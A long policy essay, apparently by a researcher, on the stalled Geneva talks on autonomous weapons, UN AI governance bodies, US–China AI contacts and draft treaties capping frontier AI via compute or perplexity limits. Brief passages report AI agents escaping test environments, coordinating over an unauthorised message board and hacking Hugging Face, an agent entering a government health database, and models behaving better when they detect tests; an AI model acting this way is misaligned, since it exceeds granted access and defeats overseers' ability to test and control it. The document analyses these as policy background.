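The United States proposed a text with no legal force. In a working paper of 4 November, it argued that governments could revise such a text more easily as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. The expert group would finish a first version by the end of 2029 and report to the next review conference in 2031, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents.

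Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year. They asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027, compared with ten days a year in the American plan. Another proposal set a 2028 deadline, with 15 days of negotiations a year, and a clear majority backed it early in the week. This account comes from Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the most detailed record of the negotiations. Løvold works for Lex International, an organisation that wants a treaty.

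Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though Jurist points out that this included states that were merely open to negotiating one. Support was wider in New York, where the General Assembly's disarmament committee had voted 163 to 5 on 29 October, with nine abstentions, for a resolution urging the convention's parties to move to negotiations. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and China abstained.

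### Russia blocks the agenda

The trouble began a week before the conference, on 12 and 13 November, when two smaller meetings under the convention, about mines and unexploded munitions, ended without adopting their agendas. Russia would approve the agendas only if observer organisations spoke at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner", and if a complaint from any party could end their session. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, explains that Russia was targeting the European Union, an observer since 1995, which had used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. The United States and Britain also objected.

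On 16 November Russia blocked the review conference's agenda, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and instead negotiated informally without the observers. They also failed to formally review how the convention was working, which is the purpose of a review conference.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

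By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed all the operative parts of the 2028 proposal as disputed. The table shows what happened to the text after that, based on Løvold's account.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
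| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts that would presumably be a protocol, then the same without that presumption |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

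The treaty's supporters made most of the concessions on Friday night. "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said in a Reuters report published by The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Delegates heard that Russia's head of delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. If so, the supporters were making concessions to someone who had no authority to offer any in return.

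### What the parties adopted

The new mandate requires the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but leaves open what kind. The instrument should specify which principles and requirements of the law of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states can implement them. The group must also consider whether that law needs codifying and developing.

The group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report to the parties' annual meeting in 2028. The report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. Both the group and the parties decide by consensus, so an opponent can block a protocol at either stage. The mandate also doesn't specify whether the instrument will prohibit anything.

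Press accounts of this result differ widely. The *Guardian* wrote of a collapse, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), and *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) was just as bleak. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, announced "a significant step forward". *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces both that statement and the less favourable assessment by the Swiss broadcaster Swissinfo, from which it takes its title.

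Swissinfo's phrase fits best. The group's previous mandate covered only elements of an instrument, but the group will now write the instrument itself, starting from the September elements, which the conference formally endorsed. The talks have therefore moved forward, though the parties had already used the verb "elaborate" in the 2021 mandate (United Nations, 2022).

### What the consensus rule explains

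The majority lost because the convention decides by consensus. If all 98 states on the campaign's list are parties, they make up more than three-quarters of the convention's 128 members, enough to win a vote under almost any rule. The need for consensus is also why a quarrel about Ukraine and the European Union could take over a conference on autonomous weapons. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus in this forum has gradually turned from an aspiration into "a requirement without which action is impossible".

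But negotiators also agreed on the Outer Space Treaty, the laser protocol and the September 2026 elements by consensus. The *Guardian* reported that the convention had produced no new law regulating weapons for 30 years. That is roughly right, although the parties adopted a protocol in 2003 on clearing unexploded munitions. A defender of consensus could say that this record only reflects what the major military powers would accept, and that a vote would not have changed their minds.

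The best explanation for the stall is that consensus makes it easy for a government to refuse. A government that expects to lose a vote has to find allies or offer amendments, but under consensus it can wait for the others to weaken their text. It can also refuse discreetly. The conference's final document records that the parties could not adopt an agenda but does not name the state that objected.

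### States that already have the weapons

The states that objected most firmly had weapons programmes to protect. Reuters listed the United States, Russia and Israel as large arms producers opposed to binding rules. Armies had already used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and in October the Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. American officials in 1963 had much less to lose because they saw little use for a bomb in orbit.

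Arms production does not predict every position, though. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey had also resisted binding rules. The diplomats did not name China, which makes most of the world's small drones. *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on 22 October France and Germany, both major arms exporters, joined a 50-state appeal for a strict negotiating mandate. At the conference, France asked for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany asked for an "international instrument".

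In 2024 Japan's government said it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement, but it preferred "effective rules" to legally binding ones and wanted every state with advanced technology to take part. If Japan joined a protocol that China, Russia and North Korea rejected, it would restrict its own forces but not theirs. A government can therefore oppose a treaty because of weapons it expects its rivals to build, even if it wants none itself.

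Russia could have joined the talks and vetoed the result, but it refused even the word "negotiate". One likely reason is that a negotiation produces a finished text, which its supporters can take to another body. After India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament in 1996, Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority.

Supporters of a treaty can point out that governments sometimes change their view of their interests, as the United States did on blinding lasers within a few months in 1995. The US Army had to give up one purchase as a result, whereas a similar change on autonomous weapons would affect programmes that several armies consider central to future wars.

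### Defining and checking software

At the November 2026 conference, the parties fought over the words "negotiate", "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Technical progress on defining the weapons would not have settled that argument. The definition had looked like the main obstacle for years, and delegates were still debating it in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). They had settled it a year later, and the parties endorsed the result in November. Verification was not the sticking point either, since the drafts contained no inspections.

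Both difficulties could still stop a treaty later. The Red Cross told the conference that the expert group had restated general principles without agreeing on the content of any specific prohibition or restriction. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict. That idea has broad support but was dropped from the September text. States would have to decide how much unpredictability to allow, and they could not test one another's software for compliance. Before signing, a government in Japan's position would want to know how anyone could detect violations.

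### The argument that existing law is enough

Russia repeated its view that existing law was enough. The United States said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomous functions, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians. The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions is a precedent for the second claim, and an awkward one for campaigners. It exempts certain weapons partly because each of their submunitions detects and attacks a single target on its own, which the drafters treated as a safeguard for civilians.

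The argument influenced the new mandate, which includes the need for new law among the questions the group must study. But it does not explain the objection to the words "prohibitions and restrictions". The law of war contains many of both, and the convention's full title begins with "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". If the existing rules are adequate, states should lose little by writing them down for one more weapon.

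Opponents reasonably reply that restating a rule can change it, because lawyers would treat any difference between the old wording and the new as deliberate. Armies are also still learning what these weapons do, and a treaty is hard to correct, as Collingridge's work would suggest.

Most governments at the conference answered that the drafters of the existing law did not have automated targeting in mind. For example, the law requires an attacker to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, but it does not specify to whom this must become apparent when no person is watching. The United States would point out that non-binding guidelines could fill this gap. However, a government could drop them whenever they became inconvenient.

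The proposed timetables give only limited support to the American claim that guidelines would work sooner. The laser protocol entered into force less than three years after its adoption. At that pace, a protocol adopted in November 2027, as the seven states proposed, would be in force by the second half of 2030. The first version of the American text was due at the end of 2029, and its final report in 2031.

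### The landmine and cluster munition treaties

After the conference, Løvold wrote that states serious about protecting people would have to pursue rules elsewhere. A week earlier, Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, had urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process". Both were thinking of two earlier bans that began with disappointment in the same forum.

In May 1996 the convention's parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban antipersonnel mines. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban. The negotiators met in Oslo, where they could decide by a two-thirds vote, and rejected the exceptions the United States wanted, including one for Korea. In Ottawa 122 states signed the treaty, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not.

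The treaty's parties have since destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. The open trade in antipersonnel mines almost ended, and the number of countries making them fell from more than 50 to about a dozen. The treaty seems to have influenced the United States too. In the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, it is known to have used only one munition of this kind, in Afghanistan in 2002.

Russia, which never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, has mined large parts of Ukraine since 2022. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had joined the treaty when they felt safe, but then withdrew, citing the Russian threat. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026.

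Cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, followed a similar path. The convention's parties failed to agree on a negotiating mandate in November 2006, and Norway opened separate talks three months later. In May 2008, 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin. By the end of 2023, the states that joined the ban had destroyed all their declared stocks, nearly 1.5 million munitions. But Russia and Ukraine, which have not joined, have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023.

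### The nuclear ban and the General Assembly

The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons was negotiated differently, at a conference that the General Assembly voted to call in December 2016 and that no single state could block. More than 70 states have joined the treaty, but no state has given up a warhead because of it. The landmine and cluster munition treaties achieved more because many of their members, including Britain, France and Germany, owned the weapons and destroyed them, while members of the nuclear ban had no warheads to destroy.

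The Assembly could call a similar conference on autonomous weapons by majority vote. Fewer countries would support this than the 163 that voted for the October 2026 resolution, because that resolution sent the matter back to Geneva. A treaty made in New York would resemble the landmine ban only if countries that build or buy autonomous weapons joined it, and France and Germany's hesitation in November suggests that some might not. Even if they joined, they could not prove their good faith by destroying a stockpile, because an army that removes an autonomous function from its drones can restore it with a software update.

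### Leaving Geneva, or doing both

The main argument for staying in Geneva is that the leading states take part in the talks there. Even weak rules can be worth having if those states accept them. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan rejected the landmine ban, but all five joined the convention's 1996 rules on mines, so some legal limits still apply to them.

In 2011 the United States backed a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 states, most of them supporters of the Dublin ban on cluster munitions, rejected it because they feared it would legitimise newer ones. The convention's members decide by consensus, so these states blocked the protocol, and the countries with the largest stocks were left with no treaty specifically on cluster munitions.

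States could also begin talks elsewhere without abandoning the expert group. The landmine and cluster munition bans each took 16 to 18 months from a setback in Geneva to an agreed text. At that speed, states that started straight away would finish by May 2028, probably before the experts report.

Talks outside the convention might also put pressure on the leading states. In June 2007, four months after Norway began its talks on cluster munitions, the United States stopped opposing negotiations on them in Geneva. That November the convention's parties agreed to a mandate that contained the word "negotiate".

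## United Nations work on advanced AI and proposals for a treaty

By early December 2026, no UN body had a mandate to negotiate binding rules on civilian AI. The General Assembly had created a scientific panel and an annual conference. Both were limited to non-military uses, and neither could draft a treaty. The existing draft treaties come from researchers outside government, and the strictest of them would begin with the United States and China rather than the UN.

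### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The Assembly adopted its first resolutions on AI without a vote in 2024. It approved an American text on safe and trustworthy AI in March and a Chinese text on helping poorer countries develop and use the technology in July. Both were non-binding recommendations. That September, governments agreed to set up the panel and the conference under the Global Digital Compact, which is also non-binding.

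The UN General Assembly adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) by consensus on 26 August 2025. The resolution gives the panel 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel publishes one main report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts cannot tell governments what to do about the dangers they describe.

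The conference, called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, meets for up to two days a year so that governments, companies and campaigners can compare approaches. The two ambassadors who chair the second meeting, in 2027, have its most demanding task, which is to consult governments and "agree on common understandings" about priorities. These will feed into a review of the Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. States may decide at that review whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. The resolution does not authorise the panel or the Dialogue to write duties for states.

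The United States let this resolution pass but objected to it within six months. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the American delegate asked for a recorded vote and called both bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to a UN press release. She said the UN should not try to regulate technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. Uruguay, speaking for a bloc of developing countries called the Group of 77 and China, asked for "comprehensive international frameworks" that would include them fairly.

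Governments have negotiated a binding treaty on AI outside the United Nations. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but it exempts national defence and sets no limit on how capable a system may be.

### The Geneva meeting of July 2026

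The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports just over 3,000 people and 163 national delegations. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, later said that 111 of the countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI.

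Guterres told the meeting that whole societies were being experimented on "without a plan and without consent" (Guterres, UN transcript, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He also announced a pledge on child safety, a fund for poorer countries, a network for training and an initiative on AI's environmental effects, none of which binds a government. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) count these measures among the UN's achievements in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*.

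The formal result was an 18-page summary that the two chairs published on 8 September. It gives their impressions, and states did not negotiate its wording. The chairs saw four areas of "emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The first two were that AI could do much for development if countries weighed its benefits against its risks, and that unequal access to computing power, data and skills decides which countries can benefit.

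The EJIL: Talk! article compared delegations' statements. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law. The Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, and neither did Türkiye or Japan. The article found very little in them about which forum should deal with risks to peace and security. According to the article, universal access to AI was the subject most likely to produce commitments.

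This does not help anyone who wants the Dialogue to grow into a treaty on dangerous AI, because many of the countries it brought in are asking for more of the technology, sooner. They might still support limits on a few companies in rich countries, but the meeting gave them little chance to say so. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that the forum's wide membership makes it legitimate but also makes agreement on substance harder.

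The ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will chair the Dialogue's next meeting, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page.

### The Security Council takes up frontier AI

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026. Four years earlier, five delegations had raised it, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Several recent incidents formed the background to a Security Council meeting that month. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The UN's scientific panel described the incident in a briefing paper as the Assembly opened. Days later, Australia's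 prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

On 23 September, France, which held the Security Council's presidency, convened the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the possible loss of human control. France argued that AI spreads expertise useful for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, which would bring it within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

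The Security Council, unlike the General Assembly, can bind every UN member without a treaty. It did so in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required all states to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. A similar resolution on AI would need all five permanent members, including the United States and China, to vote for it or abstain. The September meeting was only a briefing and gave no sign that they were close to agreement. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned against letting such talks "drift toward global governance", while China's ambassador took the opposite position.

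### The framework Guterres asked for

On 23 November 2026, weeks before his term ends on 31 December, Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), which reprints the UN's own report, says that he called on states to begin discussing something firmer, a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot afford these measures. He wanted governments to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

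In his opening speech, Guterres suggested a fairly modest starting point, in which countries could keep different national rules but use comparable tests and the same terms, and tell one another about serious incidents. EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that he cited the scientific panel's finding that safeguards lagged behind capabilities.

Mottley wanted more, and when asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign company's model in an emergency, she said it should be a condition of sale. A small country could require this in its own purchasing contracts without waiting for the UN, although a supplier might refuse to sell on those terms.

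The next day Guterres told the Security Council that the framework needed common ways to verify risks and "credible and independent oversight", in the words of Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In the same speech he asked states to negotiate a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but he did not use that phrase about advanced AI in general. The framework could become a treaty, but he left its legal form open, much as the parties in Geneva had three days earlier with their mandate on autonomous weapons.

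### The vote on Russia's resolution

The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, voted that week on a Russian draft resolution about AI. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The resolution, which would not be binding, endorses the UN as a place for governments to discuss civilian uses of AI and supports the panel and the Dialogue. One of its 13 paragraphs says that states must protect human rights throughout the life of an AI system.

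The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. These figures come from a UN press release, "Second Committee Approves 13 Resolutions, amid Divisions over AI Governance, International Trade", cited in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, gives 42 abstentions. EconoTimes dates the vote to 25 November, the date of the press release, but Kommersant published its story when it was still the evening of 24 November in New York. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

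The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. The European Union, represented by Ireland, complained that the text did not keep to an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Britain said the vote itself showed a lack of consensus. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, accused Western states of using tricks to put off important decisions.

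Most of these objections concern who sets the agenda, and a different sponsor might have drawn fewer of them. Many of the same governments had voted in February for the panel that this text supports. Russia's position was also convenient for Russia, because it had just refused to let the parties in Geneva negotiate on autonomous weapons, and its draft on civilian AI excluded military uses.

The vote is still a poor sign for a UN treaty, because the United States had by then opposed both a panel that is not allowed to prescribe anything and a non-binding resolution. The Assembly could set up a negotiation by majority vote without the United States, but the negotiation would not cover most of the companies building the most capable systems.

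### What the United States and China agreed

The United States and China have dealt with each other directly instead. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation calls this a narrow deal. The channel obliges neither government to limit anything, although it could stop one from mistaking a runaway program for an attack.

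In November President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Both phrases appear in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), by the columnist Catherine Thorbecke.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. In November 2024, according to the White House, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed a narrower principle, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

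The public record therefore contains a channel and some phrases each side chose separately. The American and Soviet diplomats of October 1963 also avoided a treaty, but they agreed on a single text.

### Which systems exist already

More than a billion people use AI, and the line between what it can already do and what it cannot has moved quickly.

AI agents can already carry out long technical projects. The evaluation group METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models now complete, about half the time, software tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. AI has also proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades, including the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in computer science, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*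 (2026). Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

Superintelligence does not exist yet. Anthropic's most capable public model, Claude Fable 5.2, completed 41% of the paid freelance projects in one test at least as well as a professional would. AI does not yet run AI research without people either. Informed people disagree about how long both developments will take. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, while the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation.

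METR finds that the length of task the models it tests can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continues, that length will double nearly three more times before the opening of the General Assembly session that reviews the Global Digital Compact.

### A draft ban on superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence until development could continue without risking catastrophe. People could keep using safe, existing AI applications.

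The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so the draft regulates how much computation goes into training. It presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

The limits in the table are in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. The table also shows how long 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take to reach each limit if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed.

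| Total training computation | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No duty to report | Up to 18 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance and accept monitoring | 18 days to 5 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than 5 years |

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the upper limit, to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. A separate, lower limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions and completes tasks.

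Sixteen H100s, which would have cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025, are also the draft's threshold for monitoring chips. Any connected group of chips with more computing power than that must be in a facility that the state has declared to the agreement's technical body. Someone with 16 hidden chips would need five years to break the ban, but someone with 1,600 could do it in 18 days, so inspectors would need to find even fairly modest sites.

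A limit on computation gets weaker as training methods improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train would take less than 10²⁴ three years later, and would become legal to train. The technical body could lower the limits in response, but lower limits would restrict more and more ordinary research.

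The draft therefore also bans research on methods that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify, such as ways to train large models on computers scattered over many sites. This ban is probably the draft's most intrusive part. A better algorithm may fit on a few pages, which makes it easier to hide than a data centre, and inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to find out who was working on one.

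A ban on algorithm research has also become harder to enforce since 2025, because AI now does some of this research. If an agreement let people keep today's models, they could use them to look for the algorithms it prohibits. Scher and colleagues thought their plan would have been technically sufficient in November 2025, but warned that advances in AI could make it less so. They also acknowledged that governments lacked the political will to adopt it.

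### A treaty that would allow development until it looked dangerous

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (March 2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, proposes a less drastic treaty. The paper reviews other proposals made since 2023 to find what they have in common. Barten founded the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit.

Their treaty would also set a threshold for training computation, which companies could exceed under supervision. Auditors would examine the model, as well as the company's security against theft and its process for making decisions about risk. A model might pass every safety test and still be dangerous if a criminal group could steal it, or if the company's managers could ignore a warning from their own staff.

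An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits. If the network found the risks unacceptable, it could order the company to pause. A government that doubts the danger might accept this conditional treaty more readily than a ban, because it would give up nothing unless the network found the risks unacceptable.

Under a treaty, governments would have to agree on the auditors even if they disagreed about the danger. China was not among the ten members that launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The United States, which has said in the Security Council that dialogue must not become global governance, would have to let foreign officials stop an American company's work. A clean audit may also be weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because some models can detect tests and behave better during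 them.

A pause triggered by evidence could also come too late. Under the ban, governments would halt development before anyone knows where the danger begins, whereas the conditional treaty would let companies continue until an auditor finds that point. The agents that escaped from OpenAI in July 2026 were still in test environments when they got out.

### Checking what chips are doing

Both proposals depend on computation because it leaves physical traces. The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, Colossus 2, had an estimated 946 megawatts of capacity for its computers, about as much as a large power station supplies. Satellites can detect such sites, so countries could monitor them by national technical means. Chip supply is also concentrated. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the advanced chips, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines that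 print the finest circuits. Inspectors could count chips as they left the factory and track them to their owners.

Counting AI chips would have been easier to start ten years ago. Companies have already sold millions of them, and smugglers have moved some. China is also building a supply chain that does not depend on Taiwan or the Netherlands.

It is harder to find out what a chip is doing, because a data centre that answers customers' questions uses the same hardware as one that trains a new model. Inspectors could ask for a log of all the work and repeat a random sample on their own machines to see whether the results match. They could also measure the traffic between chips, because ordinary training requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering questions requires much less traffic.

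Newer methods make that difference less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and its developers strengthen whatever led to success. Most of the computation goes into the attempts, which look much like ordinary use. Developers have been putting a growing share of their effort into this kind of training.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to check compliance. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. They conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI without exposing commercial or military secrets, since each method would cover gaps in the others. But many of the devices had not yet been built or properly tested. States signing an agreement in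 2026 would have had to rely on inspectors and informants at first, and install better equipment later.

States have accepted intrusive inspection before, including at chemical plants. In the 1960s, they agreed to ban nuclear weapons from orbit because they could do without such inspection. An AI treaty would fall somewhere between these cases, because satellites could detect a rival building a giant new data centre but not one using an existing centre for a forbidden purpose.

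### Deciding when restrictions end

A halt "until it is safe" needs someone who can judge whether the technology is safe. Otherwise the halt either becomes permanent or ends when an important member loses patience. A state that fears being trapped in the halt may refuse to join, and one that expects others to leave may secretly prepare for it to end.

Under the conditional treaty, the institutes that order a pause would presumably also lift it once the company had fixed the problem. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement with a harder condition. It would end only when people could build superintelligence without the risks that justified the ban, and no one can test that directly on a system that does not exist.

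Current evaluations fall well short of either standard. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That reasoning would not help anyone decide whether to lift a ban on superintelligence, whose capabilities would be the reason for concern.

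### Perplexity as a limit

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

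Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen and, before each word or fragment of a word, assigns probabilities to what might come next. If the model gave the fragments that actually came next probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Suppose a passage has four fragments and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 2.8 equally likely options. A better model scores lower, and a perfect one would score 1.

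A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on computation because it can account for more efficient training methods. These methods can make a model more capable without using more FLOP, but they will usually lower its perplexity. The limit would therefore cover the improvement without anyone having to find the algorithm or prohibit research on it.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, would be easy to manipulate, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

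His last point follows from how developers build models. They lower perplexity mostly in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Reinforcement learning comes later and makes the model better at completing tasks, but it does not necessarily improve the model's predictions and can make them worse. A company at the limit could therefore stop improving the first stage, use its computers for the second, and produce a much more capable agent with the same perplexity. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes a separate limit on post-training to cover that stage, but this limit brings back the problem of measuring computation.

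A developer could also easily manipulate the score by deliberately lowering the probabilities the model assigns. If the four probabilities in the example fell to 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, the model's perplexity would rise from 2.8 to 3.5 with no loss of knowledge. Scores also depend on the passage and on how a model divides words into fragments, so two companies could not compare results without first agreeing on both.

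The test passage also has to stay secret, because a model that has already seen it in training will predict it unusually well. In November OpenAI published a record of how well its models had predicted its own internal code, which outsiders do not have. That is sensible for a company tracking its own progress, but in an agreement between companies or states, each would want somebody else to hold the test.

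The limits were also supposed to be relative to human ability, and perplexity gives no useful human baseline. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with language models. People did worse than even fairly small models of the time, which could not do most office work. By this measure, AI passed human ability years before anyone considered it superhuman. Negotiators would therefore have to choose a score some distance beyond the human one and justify it with other evidence of what models with that score can do.

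Other evidence includes METR's task-length measurements and tests of whether a model can help build a biological weapon, but each has weaknesses. METR says that capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure because models now complete most of the tasks that evaluators know how to grade. A treaty could combine several measures and let a technical body revise them, as both research proposals allow in some form. The parties would then be accepting limits they had not seen when they signed. Reagan refused to do this on seabed mining, and American opponents of the Moon Agreement feared it would require the same.

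## Which conditions allowed early agreement, and whether advanced AI meets them

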